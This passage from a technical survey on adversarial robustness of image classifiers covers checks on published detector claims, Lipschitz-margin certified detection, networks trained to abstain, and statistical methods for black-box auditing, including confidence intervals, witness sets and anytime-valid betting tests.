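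A detector that passes the check may still be weak. The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed, and Hosseini and colleagues later reduced its detection rate to 2.2%. The check cannot be applied to a paper that reports only AUROC. It also does not cover adversarial patches, which alter one connected area of a picture by any amount, because the usual measure of patch size does not obey the triangle inequality.

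### Checking the layer-inconsistency detector

*A Few Large Shifts* reports "system robust accuracy", which must be converted before it can be compared. Among images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, it is the share whose attacked version is either rejected or still labelled correctly. The measure does not penalize rejecting clean images. The last column below accounts for those rejections and treats each attack as if it were the strongest possible. All the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the relevant classifier is the best one at half that budget, 4/255, which had a robust accuracy of about 79% in Tramèr's comparison.

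| Attack | Clean images rejected | System robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free attack on the classifier only | 5% | 97.6% | at least 86% |
| Orthogonal PGD | 50% | 80.8% | at most 50% |
| PGD on loss and score | 5% | 20.7% | at most 21% |
| PGD on loss and score, adversarially trained classifier | 5% | 93.3% | 74% to 79% |

The first row fails the check. The system handles 88.7% of clean images correctly, and the attack succeeds on at most 2.4%, which leaves at least 86%. This would imply a classifier well above the 79% record. The third row justifies the suspicion, because an attack aimed at the same detector lowers the figure to 21% or less.

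The threshold in the second row rejects half of all clean images, so the system can succeed on at most the other half, even though its system robust accuracy of 80.8% is comparable to that of the best classifier.

The last row assumes that the adversarially trained classifier labels 85% of clean images correctly, about the same as the large TRADES network. The attack succeeds on 6.7% of those, which leaves 79%, and rejecting clean images can remove up to 5 more points, for a range of 74% to 79%. This is no higher than the known record, so the check gives no reason to doubt the claim. With a clean accuracy of 90%, the range would be 79% to 84%, and the claim would begin to look surprising. The 79% record dates from 2021, and any better classifier since then would make the claim easier to believe.

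### Certified detection from a Lipschitz bound

Tramèr's reverse construction needs an exhaustive search for a nearby input with a different label. A bound on how fast the logits can change makes the search unnecessary. Let g(x) be the logits for an input x, and suppose that the classifier has a Lipschitz constant L, so that

‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

for all inputs u and v, with both lengths measured in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose an attacker moves a picture x by at most ε and changes its label from cat to dog. Write γ(x) for the margin of the clean picture and γ(x̂) for that of the attacked one. Cat leads dog by at least γ(x) at first, and dog leads cat by at least γ(x̂) afterwards. The difference between the two logits therefore has to move by at least γ(x) + γ(x̂). The flip inequality of Kalita and Singh rests on the fact that this difference can move by at most √2 times the displacement of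 the logits, which here is at most Lε. Hence

γ(x) + γ(x̂) ≤ √2 Lε

The defender does not know γ(x), but γ(x) is never negative, so γ(x̂) is at most √2Lε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin at or below √2Lε therefore catches every label change within the budget, however the attacker produced it.

In the first example, the attack changed every colour value of a cat picture by 8/255, an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. If all the weights have the same size, no perturbation of that length can change the lead of cat over dog by more than 1.93, so this limit replaces √2Lε. The clean margin of 1.26 and the attacked margin of 0.67 add up to exactly 1.93. The rule rejects the attacked picture but also the clean one, because both margins are below the limit.

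Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, prove the same inequality and test the rule on SortNet, a network whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1. The guarantee held, and the rule rejected every successful attack on CIFAR-10. It also rejected 10.5% of clean images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. (Their discussion gives 35% to 41% at a budget of 0.5, but those figures belong to detectors without the full guarantee.)

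The baseline for comparison rejects an input if SortNet's own certified radius is smaller than ε, and it had an FPR of 86% at a budget of 0.5. The certified radius is the distance within which the label provably cannot change, which is γ/(√2L) in the ℓ2 norm. Rejecting an input when this radius is below ε is the detector's rule rearranged, so the detector's lower FPR must come from something other than the inequality, perhaps a different constant in the baseline's radius.

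The threshold is also higher than it needs to be for robust risk with detection. If the defender halves it to t = √2Lε/2, any clean picture with a margin above t is accepted, and any attacked version of it with a different label has a margin below 2t − t = t, so the detector rejects it. If the clean margin is t or less, the detector rejects the clean picture, which already counts as a failure. In the example, t is about 0.97, so the detector accepts the clean cat, whose margin is 1.26, and rejects the attacked one, whose margin is 0.67. On SortNet, the halved threshold for a budget of 0.5 equals the full threshold for a budget of 0.25, so its FPR must lie between 10.5% and 31.5%, compared with 58.5% for the full threshold at 0.5.

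This is the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorems. The halved threshold leaves pictures with low margins unprotected. An attacker could start from one that the system would reject unaltered and find a version that it accepts and mislabels. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues require the detector to catch these attacks too.

### Estimating the bound for an ordinary network

For ordinary trained networks, computable limits on L are so large that the rule would reject almost everything. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore estimate a local value from each received input z. Their simpler detector, D_Adv, works as follows:

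1. Record the predicted label of z and its margin, γ(z).
2. Run up to ten steps of a gradient attack within ε of z, stopping if the label changes. Call the result z′.
3. Measure how far the original label leads the best other class at z′, and call this lead m. It is negative if the label has changed.
4. Estimate the constant as L′ = (γ(z) − m)/(√2ε).
5. Reject z if γ(z) + m ≤ √2L′ε.

Substituting step 4 into step 5 gives γ(z) + m ≤ γ(z) − m, which simplifies to m ≤ 0. The estimated constant cancels out, so D_Adv rejects an input exactly when its own attack changes the label or produces a tie with another class. This is Tramèr's reverse construction with a quick gradient search instead of an exhaustive one and a radius of ε instead of ε/2.

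The second detector, D_lc, also moves from z to a nearby point where the predicted label has a larger margin, and uses that point in its estimate. A label change in step 2 always triggers this detector as well. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for VGG16, a standard network. "Certified" is the share of successful attacks that the detector rejected and that met the paper's condition for a formal guarantee.

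| ℓ2 budget | FPR, D_Adv | Certified, D_Adv | FPR, D_lc | Certified, D_lc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.3% | 63.2% | 15.6% | 62.4% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 76.4% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 82.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% |

Both detectors rejected every image from BIM, the attack behind these figures. According to the paper's summary, they rejected all the attacks evaluated on this network, with 62% to 82% certified, but in its detailed results, detection of Carlini and Wagner's attack was as low as 98.8% at the smallest budget. At a budget of 0.5, perfect detection means little, since a detector that rejected 93.6% of all inputs at random would catch 93.6% of attacks.

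The FPR is the share of clean images that the ten-step search can flip, so a more robust classifier should lower it. After adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the FPR of D_lc at that budget fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and D_lc still caught 99.6% of PGD attacks. On the standard network, an ℓ∞ version with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, caught every attack but rejected 90.5% of clean images.

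Zhao and colleagues' detector, A²D, also attacks each input, but it counts the steps until the label changes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared A²D with D_lc on 500 ImageNet images, using a vision transformer as the classifier.

| ℓ2 budget | TPR, D_lc | FPR, D_lc | TPR, A²D | FPR, A²D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 89.5% | 11.2% |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
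| 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 93.1% | 11.2% |

At the two smaller budgets, D_lc catches more attacks than A²D and rejects fewer clean images. At the larger budgets, it catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images, so a fair comparison would set both detectors to the same FPR. Using D_lc also requires knowing the attacker's budget, because ε sets its search radius, whereas A²D uses the same threshold for every budget.

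### Can an attacker influence the estimate?

SortNet's constant holds for every pair of inputs, so the attacker cannot change it. The local estimate, however, comes from the received image, which the attacker controls.

The paper's certificate requires L′ to be at least (γ(x) + γ(x̂))/(√2‖x̂ − x‖). This bound depends on the clean image x, so a defender cannot check it when an image arrives. Researchers can check it only in experiments where they have both x and x̂. The certified share therefore applies only to the attacks tested, not to new ones.

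For D_Adv, the condition means that the search has to reach a point where the attacker's label trails another class by at least the clean picture's margin. The clean picture is such a point and lies within the budget, so a perfect search would meet the condition for every successful attack. But a ten-step search may stop too early or go in the wrong direction.

An attacker can exploit this by pushing the image as far into the wrong class as the budget allows, so that the search has further to go to get back. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried this with 100 optimisation steps. On CIFAR-10, the certified share fell to between 3% and 30.5%, depending on the budget and the detector, although both detectors still rejected every successful attack. On ImageNet, at a budget of 0.1, 14.1% of attempts fooled the classifier and D_Adv accepted 12.6% of those, so 1.8% of all attempts got past both. The highest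 such share in the ImageNet tests was 2.8% for D_Adv and 0.9% for D_lc.

A larger, more cautious estimate of L′, taken from several searches, raised the certified share to between 67.5% and 99.5% under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. In the tests with ordinary attacks, it raised the FPR by up to 7.3 percentage points and roughly doubled the running time. The certificate still depends on the unseen clean picture.

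The adaptive attack maximises the wrong class's margin but does not target the defender's search. To evade D_Adv, an attacker needs a mislabelled image from which ten gradient steps fail to find a label change, even though one exists within the budget. The attacker could look for places where the gradient is nearly zero or points the wrong way, which can happen when a classifier is very confident. The low evasion rates are evidence of robustness to this one attack only, and the guarantee for SortNet does not extend to these detectors.

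### Training a network that can abstain

In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues instead trained a single network with an extra "abstain" class and proved its behaviour on each test image. For a picture of a cat, the proof has to show that at every point within the budget, either cat or abstain scores at least as high as every wrong class.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) explains how interval bound propagation can establish this. The method starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget, computes lower and upper bounds on each unit in the next layer, and continues through the network to the logits. The resulting ranges always contain the true values but can be much too wide. For example, if two units both equal the same pixel value, which lies between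 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the method treats them as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

The proof cannot check cat and abstain separately. Suppose that cat leads dog by 0.5 + s and abstain leads dog by 0.5 − s, where s varies from −1 to 1 with the perturbation. Each lead is negative for some s, but their average is always 0.5, so at least one of the two is always ahead of dog. A verifier can look for a weighted average of the two leads that never falls below zero.

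A network that always abstained would pass this test on every image. The training loss therefore includes the ordinary cross-entropy on clean images, alongside a term for correct labels under attack and a term that accepts either the correct label or abstention. The weights on these terms set the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

Tramèr lists this network's certified robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 as 37% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, which gives certified errors of 63% and 68%. These errors are also upper bounds on the clean error, including abstentions, because his definition does not count an image as a success if the network mislabels or rejects it when clean. The true clean errors may be much lower. The large TRADES network has a lower error under AutoAttack at 8/255, but there is no proof that a better attack would not raise it.

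Certified classifiers without an abstain class reached 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, close to the abstaining network's results at twice those budgets. Tramèr takes this as support for his factor of two, but gives it less weight than his comparison of untested claims. With enough computation, anyone can certify a robust classifier by checking every input within the budget, so a slow classifier with a better certificate would not be surprising.

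Baharlouei and colleagues use several abstain classes because a single class may not cover all the adversarial versions of an image. In principle, an extra layer could merge them into one class without changing the network's decisions, but that layer would widen the intervals. In a test on 400 points, a small network with two abstain classes left 13 points unverified, while an equivalent network with one abstain class and an extra layer left 21.

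Adding more abstain classes did not help by itself, because training sent all the adversarial images to a few of them. Baharlouei and colleagues then added a regulariser that spreads the images across the classes. They report that certified accuracy rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST compared with a single abstain class, while clean accuracy stayed about the same.

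## Auditing robustness from a fresh sample and queries

Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant or interval bounds require the classifier's weights, and some require control over its training. A hospital that buys an image classifier usually has neither, but it can submit scans, see the classifier's outputs, and collect new scans of the kind it expects to use. This is enough to run an audit, which is a statistical test of a claim such as "the classifier mislabels at most 1% of this hospital's scans".

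### What the auditor may see

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things a developer could let an auditor examine: the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. They argue that an auditor can determine how a system behaves only by examining the trained model, because the same training data can produce many models. Two teams that train on the same pictures but choose different architectures or learning settings may get classifiers that differ in accuracy and robustness. Knowing the training procedure isn't enough either, though it can expose questionable choices.

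An auditor may have more or less access to the trained model. The table assumes that the auditor also has a fresh sample of inputs with their true labels.

| Auditor sees | What this permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Estimating the error rate, and how often a chosen random change alters the label; searching for failures by trial and error | Whether untried perturbations cause failures, unless the auditor knows the classifier's general form |
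| Probabilities or logits | Also measuring margins and divergences, and estimating gradients for a stronger attack | Usually the same question, though the auditor can search better |
| Weights | Also computing exact gradients and, for some networks, proving that no perturbation within budget changes an image's label | Images for which the proof fails and the attack finds nothing |

An auditor who has the weights can also analyse robustness to random noise. *BaB-prob* (2025) tests whether a correctly classified image keeps a required margin with at least a chosen probability under Gaussian noise. It splits the problem into cases according to the values inside the network.

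Queries alone cannot answer every question about a classifier, however many the auditor makes. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) call a property testable if any two classifiers that give the same answer to every input must share that property. The error rate on a given population is testable, but the developer's reasons for choosing a training method are not, because two developers could reach the same classifier for different reasons.

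### Where the sample comes from

A classifier's error rate in use is an average over the inputs it will receive. Because the classifier is fixed once training ends, its error rate on a random sample of those inputs is an unbiased estimate of that average, whatever the training set contained.

The training set is a poor substitute for a fresh sample. Adversarial training can reach perfect robust accuracy on the training images, so an auditor who tested only those might find no failures. The auditor should collect the sample independently, because a developer who supplied it could include training images or leave out difficult ones.

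A sample from the wrong population does more harm than a small sample. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of daytime photographs and 10% of night photographs, and half the photographs it classifies in use are taken at night, so its overall error rate is 5.5%. An auditor who tests 10,000 daytime photographs will get a narrow confidence interval around 1%, and testing more of them will only narrow it further. An auditor who has tested both kinds separately and knows how common each is in use can correct the estimate with a weighted average.

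The same applies to perturbations. *ProCerDCL* (2026) describes a tool for checking compiler-optimised neural networks, in which each verdict applies to a named distribution of inputs. If an auditor replaces random pixel noise with random patches, the statistical method stays the same, but the result now applies to patches instead of noise.

### What a count of failures shows

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 independent inputs and the classifier gets all of them right. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000. At a rate of 0.3%, that is 0.997^1000, or just under 5%. Higher rates make a perfect score even less likely, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%, though it may not be zero.

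Yadav and colleagues use the same reasoning to plan an audit. If failures occur at a rate of at least ε, about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random trials are enough to find one with probability 1 − δ. For a rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this gives about 3,000 trials.

If the classifier fails on 20 of the 1,000 inputs, the estimated failure rate is 2%, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The interval excludes rates that would make the observed count implausible. If the true rate were 1.2%, 20 or more failures would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 3.1%, 20 or fewer would be about equally rare.

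A more familiar formula, the Wald interval, takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 20 failures it gives 1.1% to 2.9%, which is close. For zero failures its standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 0%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests automated control policies as black boxes, rejects the Wald interval because it is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where safety claims usually lie.

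The exact interval requires independent trials. If an auditor makes ten altered copies of each of 100 photographs, the 1,000 trials are not independent, because copies of one photograph tend to fail together. In the extreme case where either all ten copies of a photograph fail or none do, the audit has only 100 independent trials. Observing no failures then bounds the failure rate at 3%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give.

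An auditor who counts failures also needs a rule for deciding whether the classifier passes when the evidence is unclear. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption. Suppose at most 1% of inputs may fail, and the auditor runs 1,000 trials at the 5% significance level. If the auditor presumes that the classifier complies, overturning that presumption requires at least 16 failures. If the auditor presumes that it does not comply, the developer has to show 4 failures or fewer. With 5 to 15 failures, the initial presumption determines whether the classifier passes.

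The presumption also affects how much data a developer wants to release. If the developer is presumed compliant, a classifier that fails 2% of the time, twice the limit, would be caught in 14% of audits with 100 trials and about 85% of audits with 1,000. If the developer is presumed noncompliant, 100 trials can never clear it, because even a classifier that fails 1% of the time would have no failures in 37% of such audits. A test can reject a null hypothesis at a chosen significance level but can't confirm one. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, asks for statistically significant results without naming the null hypothesis.

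### Attacks give a lower bound

So far, each trial has had a definite outcome because the classifier either gets an input right or doesn't. For worst-case robustness, the auditor wants to know whether any perturbation within budget would cause an error. A successful attack proves that such a perturbation exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 200 of 1,000 sampled images. The exact interval for its success rate on new images is 17.6% to 22.6%. The lower end is also a valid lower bound on the share of vulnerable images, but the upper end applies only to this attack, since a better one could succeed on 50% of new images without contradicting the audit.

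AutoAttack lowered the large TRADES network's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 percentage points from the figure that an earlier PGD attack had given. With 10,000 test images, the random error in such a figure is about one percentage point, so the better search changed the result by more than the random choice of images could explain. Running the PGD attack on more images would have reduced the random error but not corrected the overestimate.

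### Random and worst-case perturbations

An auditor who cannot search well for adversarial inputs might try random perturbations instead. These give a definite count and a valid interval, but only for a much milder threat.

A linear score, such as the cat score minus the dog score, has a weight vector w. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. The worst perturbation points directly against w, so its cosine is −1. For a random direction in n dimensions, the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and √3,072 is about 55, so a random perturbation typically changes the score about 1/55 as much as the worst one of the same length.

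In the example used throughout, the clean cat has a margin of 1.26 over dog, and the worst perturbation with a budget of 8/255 lowers it by 1.93. A random perturbation of the same ℓ2 length typically changes the margin by about 0.035. To change the label, a random perturbation would have to lower the margin by 36 standard deviations, which has a probability below 1 in 10^370. An auditor who tried 1,000 random perturbations would almost certainly see no label changes. The auditor could then correctly report with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of random perturbations change the label, even though an attacker who knows the weights would succeed at the first attempt.

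Deep networks are not linear, so the factor of 55 is only a guide. But the failure rate under random perturbations differs from the failure rate under worst-case perturbations, and no number of random trials turns an estimate of the first into a bound on the second. Random perturbations are the right test for camera shake or lens blur, where nobody is choosing the worst case.

### What PRoA certifies

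Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, test this kind of everyday robustness for one image at a time. The auditor chooses a type of change, such as rotation by up to 35°, and a tolerated failure rate τ, which they set at 5%. The test asks whether a random change of that type would alter the label with a probability of at most τ. It needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights, and works as follows:

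1. Record the class probabilities for the original image, and let d be half the gap between the two highest.
2. Apply a random change and record the new probabilities. If no class has moved by as much as d, the label cannot have changed, because the leader has lost less than half the gap and no rival has gained more than half. Count this as a pass.
3. Repeat, keeping track of the share of passes and of an error margin that shrinks as the number of samples grows.
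4. Certify the image once the share of passes minus the error margin reaches 1 − τ. Refuse it once the share plus the error margin falls below 1 − τ. Otherwise keep sampling, up to a limit.

For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), d is 0.25. A change that produces (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) passes, since the largest movement is 0.2. A change that produces (0.42, 0.35, 0.23) fails, even though the label is still cat. The test is stricter than necessary, and an auditor could instead count label changes, which requires only labels. Both methods compare against the classifier's own prediction for the original image, so a certificate shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

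An ordinary interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and this test stops when the result is clear. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend therefore use a wider error margin that holds at whatever point sampling stops:

error margin = √( (0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n )

Here n is the number of samples so far and 1 − δ is the confidence. The flexibility requires many more samples when failures are rare. With no failures and 95% confidence, the formula needs about 2,430 samples to certify a failure rate of at most 5%. An exact test with a fixed sample size needs 59, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Most of the difference arises because the formula doesn't account for how little outcomes vary when nearly all are passes. The ImageNet experiments used a much higher confidence level and averaged between 2,420 and 9,950 samples per image.

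The table shows results for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 images. "Certified" is the share of images that passed the test with τ at 5% and a confidence of 99.99%. The grid search tries many settings of each change and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

| Change | Accuracy, random changes | Certified | Accuracy, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
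| Rotation, up to 35° | 76.8% | 32.0% | 26.9% |
| Shift, up to 30% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 62.8% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 30% | 92.7% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 18.1% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

For shifts, the certified share is 16.6 percentage points higher than the accuracy under grid search. Most of that gap must come from images that the model misclassifies under some shifts, but no more than 5% of them. If 1% of random shifts change an image's predicted label, the image can pass the test, but an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts will find a shift that works about 95% of the time.

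Robustness to small pixel perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness to these changes either. A second network, adversarially trained against an ℓ2 attack, had a higher certified share than the first under blur (18.8%) but a lower share under rotation (15.4%).

Generalising from the tested images to a population adds more uncertainty. In one ImageNet test, 57.8% of 500 images were certified as robust to rotation. Even if every certificate is right, the share in the population could plausibly be between 53% and 62%.

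### Certification with a limited number of queries

If neither random trials nor a failed search can rule out an attack, an auditor might ask whether any query-based method could. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study this question in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* for an auditor who sees only labels. The auditor knows which class the classifier belongs to, such as all linear classifiers, but not which member it is. Certification means estimating the robust risk, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong or that have a differently labelled point within budget. The estimate must be within a chosen error with high probability, for every population and every classifier in the class, using a limited number of samples and queries.

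An auditor can certify the robustness of linear classifiers in the plane against an adversary with an ℓ1 budget of 1. The points within budget of an input form a diamond with four corners. If all four corners get the same label as the centre, they lie on the same side of the classifier's straight boundary, and so does the whole diamond. Five queries are therefore enough to determine whether the input is vulnerable, and comparing the centre's label with the true label shows whether it is misclassified. By a standard bound, 738 inputs are enough to estimate the robust risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, which takes 3,690 queries.

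Ashtiani and colleagues call such a set of points a witness set, because its labels are enough to decide whether an input is vulnerable. Witness sets can be very large in higher dimensions. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images, the ℓ1 diamond has 6,144 corners, and the ℓ∞ cube has 2^3072, or about 10^925, which is too many to check.

Certification becomes impossible, even in the plane, when the diamond is replaced with a disc (the ℓ2 version). For any finite set of points the auditor queries, some line cuts off a sliver of the disc that contains none of them. The auditor would get the same answers if the line missed the disc, so it cannot tell from them whether the input is vulnerable.

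The auditor can avoid this problem by accepting a less exact answer. In tolerant certification, the estimate may lie anywhere between the robust risk at radius 1 and the robust risk at radius 1 + γ. A regular polygon fits between the two circles, and its corners serve as the witness set. Eight corners are enough for γ = 0.1, and 23 for γ = 0.01.

Tolerance doesn't help if the class contains classifiers with isolated failures. Ashtiani and colleagues give the example of classifiers that label a single unknown point 1 and everything else 0. The auditor can't find that point with any finite number of queries, so it can't tell whether the point is inside the budget. The VC dimension, the usual measure of a class's complexity, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is only 1 for this class, so a small VC dimension isn't enough for certification. For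 an ordinary deep network, an auditor with labels alone has no comparable knowledge of the boundary's shape and can't rule out such isolated failures.

The paper also shows that robust learning needs few examples for a class of classifiers if three conditions hold. First, there is an adversary for the class that finds an adversarial example for every sampled input that has one, queries only points within budget, and needs a fixed number of queries per input. Second, some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. Third, the class is properly compressible, which means that a small part of any labelled sample is enough to rebuild a classifier from the class that fits the whole sample.

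The proof adds all the adversary's queries to the training sample, which makes it larger by a constant factor. If a learned classifier agrees with the true classifier on every point in the enlarged sample, the adversary makes the same queries and gets the same answers from both. It therefore finds adversarial examples for the learned classifier only where the true classifier also has them. Ordinary learning on the enlarged sample thus also makes the learned classifier robust on the original inputs, and the compression argument extends this result to new inputs.

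The theorem also implies that no adversary of this kind exists where robust learning needs many examples. Ashtiani and colleagues suggest that the apparent difficulty of robust learning may matter less in practice, because adversarial examples would be hard to find. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) takes a related approach, treating black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of a scale set by the number of queries. It proves a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, a measure of how uncertain they are.

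An auditor should be cautious about relying on either argument. The theorem rules out an adversary that never fails, but a real attacker needs to succeed on only some of the vulnerable images and may have the model's weights. The theorem also means that a failed search is weakest as evidence when adversarial examples are hard to find.

A developer could make the search easier by returning explanations along with labels. Yadav and colleagues study counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. For a linear classifier, an auditor needs only one to tell whether a chosen feature, such as a loan applicant's postcode, affects the decision. The distance from an input to its counterfactual is the input margin, so one truthful explanation would show whether an image is vulnerable to an ℓ2 attack. For a large network, though, the developer could only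 estimate this distance, and the auditor would have to trust the estimate.

### A no-flip certificate from unlabelled data

An auditor who sees logits can get a cheaper guarantee for a short list of harmless changes. Kalita and Singh build it from their flip inequality, under which an operator can change an image's label only if the margin is at most √2 times the distance it moves the logits. The auditor needs images from the population of interest but not their labels:

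1. Apply the six mild operators from the consistency score to each calibration image.
2. For each image, record √2 times the largest logit displacement that any operator causes.
3. Choose a level β and set the threshold from these numbers by split-conformal calibration. With 1,000 images and β at 5%, it is the 951st smallest.
4. Certify a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold.

If an operator changes the label of a certified image, the image's displacement number must exceed the threshold, and the calibration limits the probability of that to β. Calibration takes seven classifier passes per image, but each new image needs only one.

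The audit can use probabilities instead of logits if the classifier reports all of them precisely. Their logarithms equal the logits apart from the same constant added to every class. Subtracting the average from each set of logarithms removes this constant and leaves the margin unchanged. The subtraction may shorten the displacement but never lengthens it, so the certificate still holds and may cover more images.

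Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 runs with convolutional networks and transformers on four datasets.

| Level β | Images certified | Certified and changed, average | Certified and changed, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

No run exceeded its limit at any level. Certified images were also classified correctly more often, with 98.9% accuracy at the 5% level compared with 82.6% for the rest. The certificate selects images with large margins, which tend to be easier to classify, but it doesn't cause or guarantee the higher accuracy.

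At the 5% level, the certificate covered 63.5% of STL-10 images for transformers but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks, whose margins were small compared with their displacements. The guarantee limits the probability that an image is certified *and* changes its label, not the probability of a change among certified images. If only 1.2% of images are certified, the 5% limit holds even if every one of them changes. At 63.5% coverage, the guarantee allows changes in up to 7.9% of certified images. The measured rates were much lower than these limits, averaging roughly one change per thousand certified images.

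The guarantee also requires new images to be exchangeable with the calibration images. When Kalita and Singh calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted ones, the certificate covered between 0.02% and 0.8% of the corrupted images, and none of those changed label. This is reassuring for those corruptions, but a different shift could increase the displacements without reducing the margins, and the proof would not apply.

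The certificate also does not cover adversarial perturbations, which are not among the six operators. A clean image with a certified margin may still be vulnerable to a perturbation chosen to move the logits further than any mild operator does. An already attacked image can even receive a certificate, because PGD often gives the wrong class a large margin.

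## Audits that search for failures or for traces of the data used

An exact confidence interval for a failure rate assumes that the auditor chooses the sampling method and sample size before seeing any results. Auditors often adjust both as results come in. For example, an auditor who finds two errors on scans from an old machine will want more scans from that machine, and may stop once the evidence looks convincing.

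When inputs are chosen this way, the share that fail no longer estimates the overall failure rate. Suppose the old machine produces 5% of a hospital's scans, and the classifier mislabels 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest, for an overall failure rate of about 1%. If 80 of the auditor's 100 scans come from the old machine, about 8 will fail. The exact 95% confidence interval for 8 failures in 100 is 3.5% to 15.2%, which excludes the true overall rate.

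Even with random inputs, choosing when to stop an audit can raise the chance of rejecting a true claim. An exact test at the 5% level rejects a claimed failure rate of 1% after one failure in at most 5 trials, or two failures in at most 35. If the true rate is exactly 1% and the auditor runs the test after every trial, the chance of a false rejection within 35 trials is 8.3%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps checking is certain to reject the claim eventually, even if it is true.

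### Betting against a claim

An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee however often the auditor looks at the data and whenever sampling stops. One way to build such a test is to treat the audit as a series of bets. Say the developer claims that the classifier fails on at most 1% of inputs. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the rate is 5%. Each outcome multiplies the stake by its probability at 5% divided by its probability at 1%:

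- A failure multiplies the stake by 0.05/0.01 = 5.
- A pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, the auditor loses on average. No stopping rule can make a fair or losing game profitable, so the average final stake is at most 1. If the auditor stops when the stake reaches 20, at most 5% of audits can get there, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. An auditor who rejects the claim at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false rejection, even without a planned sample size. This result is Ville's inequality, and statisticians call such a running stake an e-process.

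Five failures in 100 trials give 5⁵ × (0.95/0.99)⁹⁵, or about 62, which is well above 20. Four failures give only about 12, although an exact test with a sample size of 100 fixed in advance would reject after four. The test that lets the auditor stop at any time therefore needs one more failure here, but it can reject much sooner if the classifier is bad, for example after two failures in the first seven trials.

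The bet works best if the auditor guesses the failure rate correctly. If the auditor bets on 5% and the true rate is 5%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 70 trials. If the true rate is 2%, the claim is still false, but the stake shrinks in the long run because a bet on 5% grows only when the true rate is above about 2.5%.

The auditor may also choose each input based on earlier answers. The bet stays fair or losing as long as the chance of failure on the next input, given the results so far, is at most 1%. A classifier that fails on 1% of all scans does not meet this condition if the auditor can choose scans from the old machine, where it fails more often. To test with freely chosen inputs, the auditor therefore needs a claim about every group of inputs, not just the average.

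### Two opposed hypotheses

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues set up two such claims and bet against both. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. A failure mode is a group that makes up at least a chosen share of the inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's accuracy is below a required level q. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find one, meaning that from some point within the first m cases onwards, every group the auditor picks has an accuracy below q.

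Rejecting the model's hypothesis means the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit. Because the two hypotheses cannot both be true, the auditor can run both tests at the 5% level, stop at the first rejection, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false rejection. Both hypotheses can be false, however, if a failure mode exists and the auditor's strategy is too weak to find it.

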